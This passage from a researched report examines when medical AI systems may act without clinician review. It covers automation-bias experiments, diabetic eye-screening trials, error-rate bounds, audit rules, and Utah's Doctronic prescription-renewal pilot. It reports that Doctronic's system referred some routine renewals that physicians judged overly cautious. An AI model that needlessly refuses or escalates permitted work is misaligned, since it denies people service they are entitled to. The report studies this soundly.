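In the table of costs, clinicians were equally likely to be wrong on every case, but in practice the cases that a good system refers will often be hard for people too. Suppose that clinicians would be wrong on five of the 100 cases if they saw them all, and that four of those five are among the 20 that System B refers. Their error rate on the referred cases is then 20%, not 5%. A hospital that used the 5% average would expect System B to cost 60, but it would cost 120: 20 for the system's one mistake, 20 for the referrals and 80 for the clinicians' four mistakes. Having no system would cost 200, so System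 B would save 80 instead of the expected 140. Hard cases also take longer, so each referral may cost more than a clinician's average time would suggest.

Referral can also change what clinicians do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. They read written cases based on real hospital patients with severe breathing problems, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI model gave a separate prediction for each condition.

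Each clinician first handled three cases without AI, then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the model was likely to be wrong.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
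|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly swayed the clinicians, which is a reason to withhold the system's answer when referring a case. For example, nearly half of System B's answers on its 20 uncertain cases would be wrong.

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The fall in correct decisions from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. For patients with severe breathing problems, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unneeded one. In the referral rule, *h* rose from 38% to 45% because the clinicians knew the system had deferred.

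Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "the model defers to you" as a sign that the condition was absent, even though the researchers had made them confirm that it was not. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the clinicians who had used one also included more physicians and were older, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

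The experiment gave the model an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold all of its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones. A system that relied on its own confidence would show some wrong predictions and withhold more right ones. But the researchers withheld only some of the predictions for each patient. The effect might be smaller if the system referred the whole case and showed no predictions, as in most of the designs above.

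### Combining both opinions

A hospital can also combine the two opinions instead of choosing one. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) compared a radiologist who sees a model's answer with a model that uses a radiologist's answer. The task was to predict from an ordinary brain scan whether part of a tumour would light up after an injection of contrast dye. Eleven British consultant radiologists each judged 100 scans, first alone and then, within the same week, with the model's prediction. For the model supported by a radiologist, the researchers used a formula to combine its output with the radiologist's answer and confidence.

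| | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 70% | 66–74% |
| Radiologist with the model's answer | 74% | 71–78% |
| Model alone | 82% | 77–87% |
| Model with the radiologist's answer | 84% | 79–89% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to scans with and without the kind of tumour that lights up. The model gained little from the radiologists, and the intervals overlap so much that the gain could be due to chance. The radiologists' gain is also uncertain, because they always read the scans without the model first, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing them a second time. Eight of the 11 radiologists improved, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse.

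Radiologists who could see the model's answer still did worse than the model alone, so they must have rejected many of its correct answers. The radiologists were wrong about 30% of the time and the model about 18%, so the referral rule would favour acting on the model's answer on average, however little time or money a referral took. But the task was artificial, because in a hospital a radiologist who isn't sure can give the patient the dye and find out.

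The radiologists also agreed with one another more often when they could see the model's answer, with kappa rising from 0.33 to 0.49. Ruffle and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is if the radiologists agreed on right answers. But a second radiologist who has seen the same prediction is a less independent check on the first.

The model's confidence would have been useless for deciding which scans to refer. On a scale of 10, it averaged 9.8 when the model was right and exactly 10 when it was wrong. A hospital that referred every scan below 10 would have sent its radiologists only cases that the model had got right. After the formula added the radiologists' opinions, confidence averaged 8.4 for right answers and 6.7 for wrong ones, so the combined confidence did help to identify errors. (The paper also gives the model's overall average without the radiologists' opinions as 8.2. That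 average should lie between 9.8 and 10, so the paper presumably used more than one measure of confidence.) But the researchers had a radiologist's opinion on every scan in this comparison, and a hospital that collected one for every patient would still be referring every case.

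## How much evidence would justify acting without a clinician's review

A developer has to specify the task and the patients before anyone can judge whether a system is safe to act alone. Saying that it "detects diabetic eye disease" is too vague. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested one system at an Indian community health centre. The system detected 78.9% of the retinopathy that needed a specialist, but only 26.5% of the cases of macular oedema, a sight-threatening swelling of the central retina. Evidence that would support autonomy for the first task would count against it for the second.

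The developer also has to state the confidence above which the system acts, what it is compared with, and the highest tolerable rate of serious errors. That rate depends partly on how quickly an error does harm. In the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), an FDA official, warns that an autonomous device may carry out a wrong decision before anybody can stop it. An insulin pump's error can do harm within hours, while a missed case of early retinopathy usually leaves time for another test.

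Finally, the claim has to cover patients the system refers or cannot assess. Referral does not protect them if nobody arranges an appointment.

### Ruling out rare harm

Suppose that a developer tests a system on *n* patients and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If each case independently has a probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

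(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

MIRA's developers tested it on 574 simulated emergencies. Even if it had made no dangerous mistakes, 574 cases would have been too few to rule out a rate of 1 such mistake in 200.

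A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 cases to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. Good systems can also fail this test by chance. A system that makes a serious error in 1 of every 3,000 cases has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 cases without one, so a sensible developer would plan a study larger than the minimum.

The bound also depends on which patients are counted. If 2% of the people at a screening clinic have severe disease, 3,000 patients will include about 60 severe cases. If a system misses none of them, the result shows that it misses severe disease in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients screened. But it could still be missing 5% (3/60) of the people with severe disease, whom the clinic is trying to find.

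### When errors differ in severity

A system can have a higher success rate than a clinician and still do more harm. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two eye-screening programs, IDx-DR and RetCAD, with an ophthalmologist who read the same photographs. The 1,716 patients were at a German diabetes hospital, and the reference standard was an eye examination with dilated pupils. RetCAD gives each eye a severity score from 0 to 5.

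The table assumes that the hospital refers everyone with more than mild disease and everyone without a usable photograph. The last row uses invented weights of 1 for an unnecessary referral, 10 for a missed moderate case and 100 for a missed severe case.

| | Ophthalmologist reading photographs | RetCAD | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases missed | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Moderate cases missed | 38 | 67 | 16 |
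| Unnecessary referrals | 385 | 136 | 605 |
| Right decisions | 75% | 87% | 64% |
| Weighted harm | 1,165 | 2,106 | 965 |

RetCAD made the right decision more often than the ophthalmologist, but it missed three times as many severe cases. Its success rate was higher largely because it graded almost every photograph, while the ophthalmologist judged about 400 patients' photographs unusable, which meant referring those patients. IDx-DR had the lowest success rate but caused the least weighted harm.

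The ranking of the systems by harm depends on how much weight each type of error gets. If a missed moderate case counted as 1 and a missed severe case as 10, RetCAD would do the least harm and IDx-DR the most. People who accept the same data may therefore disagree about autonomy because they differ over how many unnecessary appointments they would accept to avoid one missed case.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RetCAD, because the table includes its verdicts on 120 patients whose photographs it had flagged as too poor to rely on. Poschkamp and colleagues also tried a much lower referral threshold, which reduced RetCAD's missed severe cases from 13 to 2 and raised its referrals from 369 to 766. But they chose that threshold using the same patients, so it would probably perform a little worse on new patients.

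### Testing the cases the system would handle alone

Good calibration across all cases is weak evidence that a system can safely act without review, because it would act alone only on its confident answers. Suppose a system states 99.9% confidence on 800 of 1,000 cases and 70% on the other 200. It gets 8 of the 800 wrong, ten times as many as its confidence implies, and exactly 70% of the 200 right. Its expected calibration error is only 0.007, which looks excellent. But if the hospital refers the 200 uncertain cases to clinicians, the remaining 800 patients face ten times the stated risk of error.

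The developer therefore has to fix the confidence threshold first and then count errors above it in new cases. To rule out a rate of one serious error per 1,000 answers the system acts on, the developer needs about 3,000 such answers without a serious error. That takes 3,750 patients if the system acts on 80% of cases, and almost 21,000 if it acts on only 14.4%, the share of questions on which MedJev was most confident.

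Each kind of action, such as clearing a patient or ordering a biopsy, needs its own count, because a combined figure would mostly describe the action the system takes most often.

### Errors that every copy shares

The rule of 3/n assumes that errors are independent. Errors at one hospital often have a common cause, such as a badly adjusted camera, so the 3,000th case from that hospital adds less information than the first. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula, where *m* is the number of cases per hospital and *r* is the correlation between errors at the same hospital:

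effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 30,000 cases come from ten hospitals and the correlation between cases from the same hospital is only 0.01, they are equivalent to about 970 independent cases. A record with no errors would then rule out error rates above about 1 in 320, rather than above 1 in 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to hospitals. Suppose a system works well at all ten hospitals in a trial. If 10% of hospitals had some feature that made it fail, there would still be a 35% chance that none of them was in the trial. Success at ten hospitals can rule out only the possibility that the system fails at more than about 26% of hospitals, however many patients each contributes.

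Larger studies do better on this point. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked for EyeArt's maker, tested this rival of IDx-DR on 101,710 past visits to 404 clinics. If researchers checked 404 clinics separately and found no failures, they could rule out failure at more than about 0.7% of clinics. But with an average of about 250 visits per clinic, they would notice only large failures.

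Testing at more hospitals doesn't help if none of them exposes the model's weakness. If a model always misdiagnoses a condition that affects 1 in 5,000 patients, a test on 3,000 patients has a 55% chance of including nobody with it. Every copy of the model will make the same mistake, causing about 2,000 errors in ten million patients. Use at that scale is plausible, since IDx-DR's maker claims its system is in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

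### The IDx-DR trial

The trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation is a useful precedent because researchers tested the system under the conditions in which clinics would use it. Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. The software immediately flagged photographs that were too poor to use. After three failed attempts, staff dilated the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times.

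For the reference standard, a certified photographer used a different camera to take three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as those given to the system, along with a scan of retinal thickness. Three readers in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote without knowing the system's results. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study in which experts and the software graded the same photographs. In the trial it reached 87%, partly because the better images revealed disease that the software's photographs could not show.

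The researchers fixed the endpoints and the system's threshold in advance. An outside company locked the software, held the results and denied the manufacturer access. These precautions matter because the manufacturer paid for the study.

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The measured values did, but the formal tests compared them with lower thresholds, 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial ruled out 75%, but the true figure could still be below 85%.

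Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 lacked a full grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have passed the formal test. Another 33 people got no verdict from the system because their photographs were too poor. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among the people with a verdict, so a clinic can't treat the lack of a verdict as reassuring.

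IDx-DR doesn't state a confidence with its verdicts, so the nearest equivalent to testing it above a confidence threshold is to check the patients it cleared. It was right about 556 of those 581 patients (96%), and the rest, about one in 23, had disease that needed a specialist. The proportion of cleared patients with disease would be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. If 10% of patients had the disease, it would be about one in 65 at the same sensitivity and specificity.

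Most of the misses were of the less dangerous kind. The system detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17%. When the researchers included the thickness scans, the system missed 4 of 51 people with sight-threatening disease, and the 95% interval for the miss rate extends to 19%. A trial of 900 people was large enough to estimate sensitivity roughly, but far too small to show that dangerous misses were rare.

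The FDA accepted this because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings would give more chances to find a missed case. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the decision summary that gives this reasoning. But the summary also describes a separate study in which staff repeated the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs produced the same result. This is good evidence of consistency, but it also means that a repeat test will seldom correct a mistake unless the disease has progressed.

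The FDA authorised health care providers to use IDx-DR only for detecting more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with photographs from one model of camera. Patients with a positive result must go to an eye specialist, and those with no result must either be tested again immediately or see a specialist too. The label also includes a warning that the system does not look for glaucoma. In the trial, six people with negative results had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that an eye doctor might have noticed when examining them in person.

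### Autonomous eye screening in use

At the German hospital, IDx-DR produced a result for only two-thirds of the patients. Among those, it detected 90% of the people with more than mild disease, but the figure falls to 53% if everyone without a result counts as undetected. The number of people missed therefore depends heavily on what happens to patients without a result. If they all see a specialist, 18 of the 313 people who need one are missed, compared with 148 if none of them does.

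The share of patients who got a verdict was low partly because of how the hospital used the system. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covered 875 patients there, many of whom were probably also in the other study. Staff never dilated pupils and could not retake photographs that the system had rejected, and 63% of patients got a verdict. In the American trial, 65% of participants had a complete set of usable photographs at the first attempt, and repeat attempts and dilation raised this to 96%.

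Patients whose photographs were unusable were older, with an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those who received a result. Small pupils and cataracts often made the photographs unusable. Among patients who received a result, the system overstated the severity of disease in 41% and understated it in 5%, so its mistakes were mostly cautious.

Screening has failed less often in other clinics. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that a primary care programme successfully screened 93.6% of patients, with fewer than 2% needing dilation. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) summarises a pooled analysis of EyeArt that found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%, but the pooled studies handled unusable photographs inconsistently. Before comparing two published sensitivities, a reader should check how each study treated patients whose photographs were unusable.

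In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, IDx-DR found no retinopathy in 795 patients, and two retina specialists agreed about every one. By the rule of 3/n, this clean record excludes an error rate above about 0.4%. But the specialists looked at the same photographs as the system, so the bound applies only to disease visible in them. In the American trial, which checked the system's results against better images, about 4% of cleared patients had more than mild disease. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American version could also clear people with mild retinopathy, but the different reference standards probably explain some of the gap.

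### Which standard a system should have to meet

The IDx-DR trial compared the system with fixed targets for sensitivity and specificity, not with clinicians. A regulator that wants a comparison has to choose from at least three options.

*Matching the average clinician* is the easiest test to run, and it has some appeal on grounds of fairness, because a patient who sees whichever doctor is free can't expect better than average. But an average hides both the variation between doctors and the severity of their mistakes. On the gastroenterology exam, for example, a system that scored 55% would have beaten the average of the four specialists but been a worse choice for patients of the best one, who scored 69%.

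*Matching the best clinician* protects those patients and makes some allowance for shared errors, since a system whose weaknesses reach every clinic ought to meet a higher standard than one doctor. But the best result in a small group is partly luck. If four equally good doctors each have a true success rate of 70% and diagnose 100 cases, the highest score will average about 75%. Most patients also never see the best specialist in the country, and a standard based on that specialist could keep a useful system from people who would otherwise not be examined at all.

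*Improving on the care patients would otherwise receive* comes closest to what matters to the patient. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly detected 33% to 73% of cases. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned young people with diabetes to autonomous screening during a routine visit or to an ordinary referral. All of those assigned to autonomous screening completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral.

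As a rough calculation, suppose 100 people have retinopathy that needs a specialist. If half of them have an examination and the examiner detects 73% of cases, about 37 would learn they need treatment. A system that gives a verdict to 96% of the 100 and detects 87% of those cases would find about 84. In ACCESS, 64% of participants with abnormal results went on to see an eye-care provider. At that rate, about 54 of the 84 would see one.

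The advantage depends on patients actually seeing a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that, in an American programme, 35.5% of patients in the AI group attended a follow-up appointment within three months, compared with 12% in the other group. If only 35.5% of the 84 saw a specialist, the total would be about 30, fewer than the 37 under the assumed usual care. This calculation is only rough because the percentages come from different groups of people, but it shows why accuracy alone can't settle the comparison.

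How soon patients get the result can also affect attendance. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda with 275 people whom an AI system had flagged. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Almost half of those who heard immediately still went without specialist care, and neither trial measured how much sight the screening saved.

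Using the care patients would otherwise receive as the standard also raises objections of principle. The same system could pass in a town with no eye doctor and fail in a city with many, which might permanently leave poorer places with worse care. A hospital can also lower the standard if it stops employing specialists because the system is available, since the system would then be compared with no care.

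These reasons justify limiting the third standard, but not dropping it. If patients will never see a specialist, it is hard to defend denying them a system that would find more disease because a specialist would do better. A reasonable rule would require the system to get better results than existing care, set a fixed limit on serious errors wherever it is used, and compare it with a specialist wherever patients can see one.

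### Monitoring and withdrawal

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous screening loses the continual feedback that clinicians' reviews provide. A hospital can still watch the system's records for signs of distribution shift, such as a rise in unusable photographs, but somebody has to examine a random sample of cleared patients to find out how many are ill.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of this kind on a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 patients. In a sample of 4,537 patients, the system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0%. It had graded all the cases it missed as moderate, so the researchers counted none of them as clinically important. The strength of that result depends on how many people in the sample had severe disease.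 If there were 200, for example, finding no important misses would rule out a rate of such misses above about 1.5%.

A small local audit can easily fail to find any missed cases. If a clinic's system clears 10,000 patients a year, 1 in every 1,000 of those patients has severe disease, and the clinic re-examines 1% of them, the audit has a 90% chance of finding no misses. Clinics that use the same system could combine their audits, although a failure at one clinic might then be hard to see in the combined results. They can also search later records for cleared patients who turned out to have severe disease before their next test, much as the MASAI researchers counted interval cancers.

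The audit result that would end a system's autonomy should be chosen before the system starts work, when nobody yet has a reason to explain it away. Suppose the limit is one serious miss in 1,000 cleared patients, and clinics audit 3,000. A system exactly at the limit would average three misses and would have seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven misses would therefore be strong evidence that the system exceeds the limit.

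Waiting for seven misses, however, would reverse the burden of proof, because the developer had to show that the system was safe before it could act alone. A more cautious rule would restore clinicians' review after two misses while someone investigated, and withdraw autonomy after seven. This rule would restore review for 80% of systems whose true miss rate was at the limit. Because two misses is a low enough threshold to catch unsafe systems early, it would also restore review for about a quarter of systems with a true rate of only 1 in 3,000.

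Some events should suspend autonomy regardless of the error count. One is a serious error whose cause would affect every copy, such as an update that swaps the left and right eyes. In that case every clinic should stop using the system, including those that have had no errors. Another is an untested change to the software or camera. IDx-DR's maker compared version 2.3 with version 2.0 before the newer one was cleared, and Innolitics gives their sensitivities as 87.7% and 87.4%. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study the company ran at eight sites for a handheld camera that covers less of the retina.

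Suspending the system can harm patients too. A hospital with eye specialists can send them the photographs the same afternoon, but a rural clinic may have nobody to read them. The clinic's plan for withdrawing the system therefore has to name the people who will take over and make sure they have time.

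## How autonomy is being granted now, and who objects

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. Doctors' organisations objected. In August, the FDA asked for advice on how to evaluate medical devices built on generative AI. Utah judges its system mainly by how often physicians agree with it, while the FDA's list of possible tests includes a test of calibration.

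### The agreement with Doctronic

The state could normally take action over software that authorises prescriptions without a licence. Utah's AI office and the state's licensing division agreed not to do so for 12 months, under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although its title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The exemption also protects physicians named on renewals for patients they never deal with. Patients keep their right to sue.

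A patient verifies their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, puts the number of eligible drugs at 192. They range from allergy tablets to apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding.

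Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits. Its two founders helped write the study. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. But the visits were for urgent care, not renewals, and a match shows only that the system and the clinician agreed.

The system must pass a request to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement doesn't set a minimum level of confidence for the system to act.

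The agreement reduces the physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medications as a later change to the contract, which at first required 250 in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported the per-group requirement in January. Each group now moves to phase two separately, after its 250 prescriptions and only if the office approves.

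The new rule is much stricter for less common drugs. Suppose 2% of renewals are for blood thinners. The first 250 renewals would then include about five for blood thinners, and five renewals without a serious error would be compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. By the rule of 3/n, 250 blood thinner renewals without a serious error would rule out rates above about 1.2%, which is still high for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

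In phase two, renewals will reach patients without a physician's approval for the first time. The agreement requires physicians to review all of these cases, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of them, which would weaken the plan considerably.

### The first results

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The table converts the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reported into numbers per 1,000 requests, but the actual sample was small.

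| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| **System passed the request to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one physician approved 97%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's physicians were also judging recommendations the system had already made. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw wrong AI predictions made more mistakes than clinicians working without AI.

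The 97% is generous because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second physician had instead reviewed every recommended renewal and questioned 9% of them, as the first had, including the 3% that neither approved, at least one physician would have questioned 15% and both would have approved only 85%.

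Some of the renewals that the first physicians questioned probably did raise a real concern, though Fierce Healthcare attributes their questions to the disagreement one would expect between reviewers. If each physician had questioned 9% of renewals at random, both would have questioned the same renewal only 0.8% of the time. They actually did so 3% of the time, so disagreement can't be the whole explanation.

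Agreement between a physician and the system also doesn't show that the patient did well. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, the system and both physicians might all approve a drug that had become dangerous. Minutes of the Utah Medical Licensing Board record a similar concern from a Dr Smith, who told colleagues that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives. To find such errors, somebody would have to check medical records or find out later whether patients were harmed.

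The pilot has produced little evidence of this kind. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the cases in which its system and physicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team found that people might be able to exploit the system deliberately, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The lack of serious incidents is encouraging, but a physician approved every renewal, so it can't show how safe the system would be alone.

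### What the results show about referral

The figures partly show how well the system recognises the cases it should refer. Of every 1,000 requests, the first physicians thought 258 needed more attention (the 193 appropriate referrals and the 65 renewals they questioned). The system referred 193 of these, or 75%. If only the renewals that neither physician approved count as mistakes, it referred 193 of 215, or 90%. In the terms of the first section, its referrals are a confidence signal with two levels, and it separates straightforward requests from doubtful ones fairly well.

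A signal with only two levels gives little help in choosing a threshold. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests the system referred too cautiously. Of every 1,000 requests, it referred 87 too cautiously and another 193 that the physicians thought belonged with them. The company can approve the 87 without approving many of the 193 only if the system can distinguish the two groups. The published figures don't measure whether it can, because they treat all 280 referrals alike.

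If the company approved all 87 and, by mistake, 20 of the 193, the system would approve 827 requests instead of 720, and physicians would have questioned 85 of them instead of 65. The number of questioned renewals would rise by nearly a third, although their share of approvals would rise only from 9% to 10.3%.

The state seems aware of the temptation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's AI office said overcaution was welcome in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it. But none of the agreement's benchmarks covers stated confidence. The phase-one benchmarks are the share of requests the system approves, the share of decisions that physicians agree with and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. Later phases add patients' and pharmacists' requests for a physician, patient satisfaction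 and speed.

### Objections from doctors and the state's replies

On 20 April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it now conflicts with another drug. Without this assessment, a patient could stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

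The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) noted that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. It added that the Board's role is advisory and reprimanded its members for acting outside a public meeting.

The officials' main argument addresses the Board's objection only for phase one. The Board believes that every renewal needs a clinician's assessment, and in phases two and three most patients will receive the drug without one. The system asks about side effects, interactions and whether the drug is working, so it attempts this assessment. The officials and the Board disagree about whether it does so well enough, and physicians' agreement with its conclusions is only indirect evidence that it does.

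The state and the Board have since formed a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students, wrote to the Board to express its own concern. It urged the Board to press for strong safeguards to protect patients and preserve physician oversight.

By then the state had proposed several changes. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. They acknowledged that a prescription database lacks test results, blood pressure readings and notes from recent hospital stays, and that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

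Even so, the officials decided not to require the full record. One reason was that an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and these are some of the people the pilot might help most. Another was that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy practices already renew prescriptions with limited information. The officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they declined.

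The comparison with existing practice is reasonable but has limits. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, but only for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, while Doctronic can renew for up to 90 days. Another difference, according to the memorandum, is that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face.

The officials also use the list of drugs to argue for a softer rule. They write in their memorandum that the list excludes medications that need routine laboratory tests, so a full record would add little safety for the rest. But they later propose that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban (another blood thinner) or chlorthalidone (a blood pressure drug) should have recent laboratory results on file. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is also on the original list, and the memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to it. The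 list therefore excludes fewer of the drugs that need monitoring than the officials say.

For blood thinners, the officials proposed asking patients about bleeding before every renewal and referring any "yes" to a physician. They also proposed a physician's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. These rules depend on the drug and the patient's answers, not on the system's confidence, so they are easy to check and hard for an overconfident system to bypass. However, they don't cover dangers that nobody anticipated. The office has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from Doctronic's list.

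Another dispute was over who is responsible for mistakes. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injured a patient. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

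### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has approved more systems since Doctronic's. August AI and Legion Health also have pilots for renewing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. Expect Fitness has a pilot for physical therapy.

The office describes stricter conditions for pilots that start new treatment, such as Nolla Health's. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Before physicians can review prescriptions after the fact instead, the system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians across hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that forbids treatment, for example during pregnancy. Full physician review resumes after a severe adverse event.

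Whether Doctronic's system would meet the 95% target depends on how approval is counted. It would fail at 91% if only the first physician's approval counted, and pass at 97% if approval by either of two physicians were enough. A developer and a regulator should agree on the counting method before they see the results, as they would with a non-inferiority margin.

Doctronic's first term ends in October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the office makes a new decision. The results of the independent review would be the most useful evidence for that decision.

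### The FDA's discussion paper

Utah's agreements can suspend only state rules. In January, the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Politico's reporting in Becker's Hospital Review. On 18 August, the agency released a broader discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

The FDA's paper contains 26 questions on subjects such as risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy and does not consider whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

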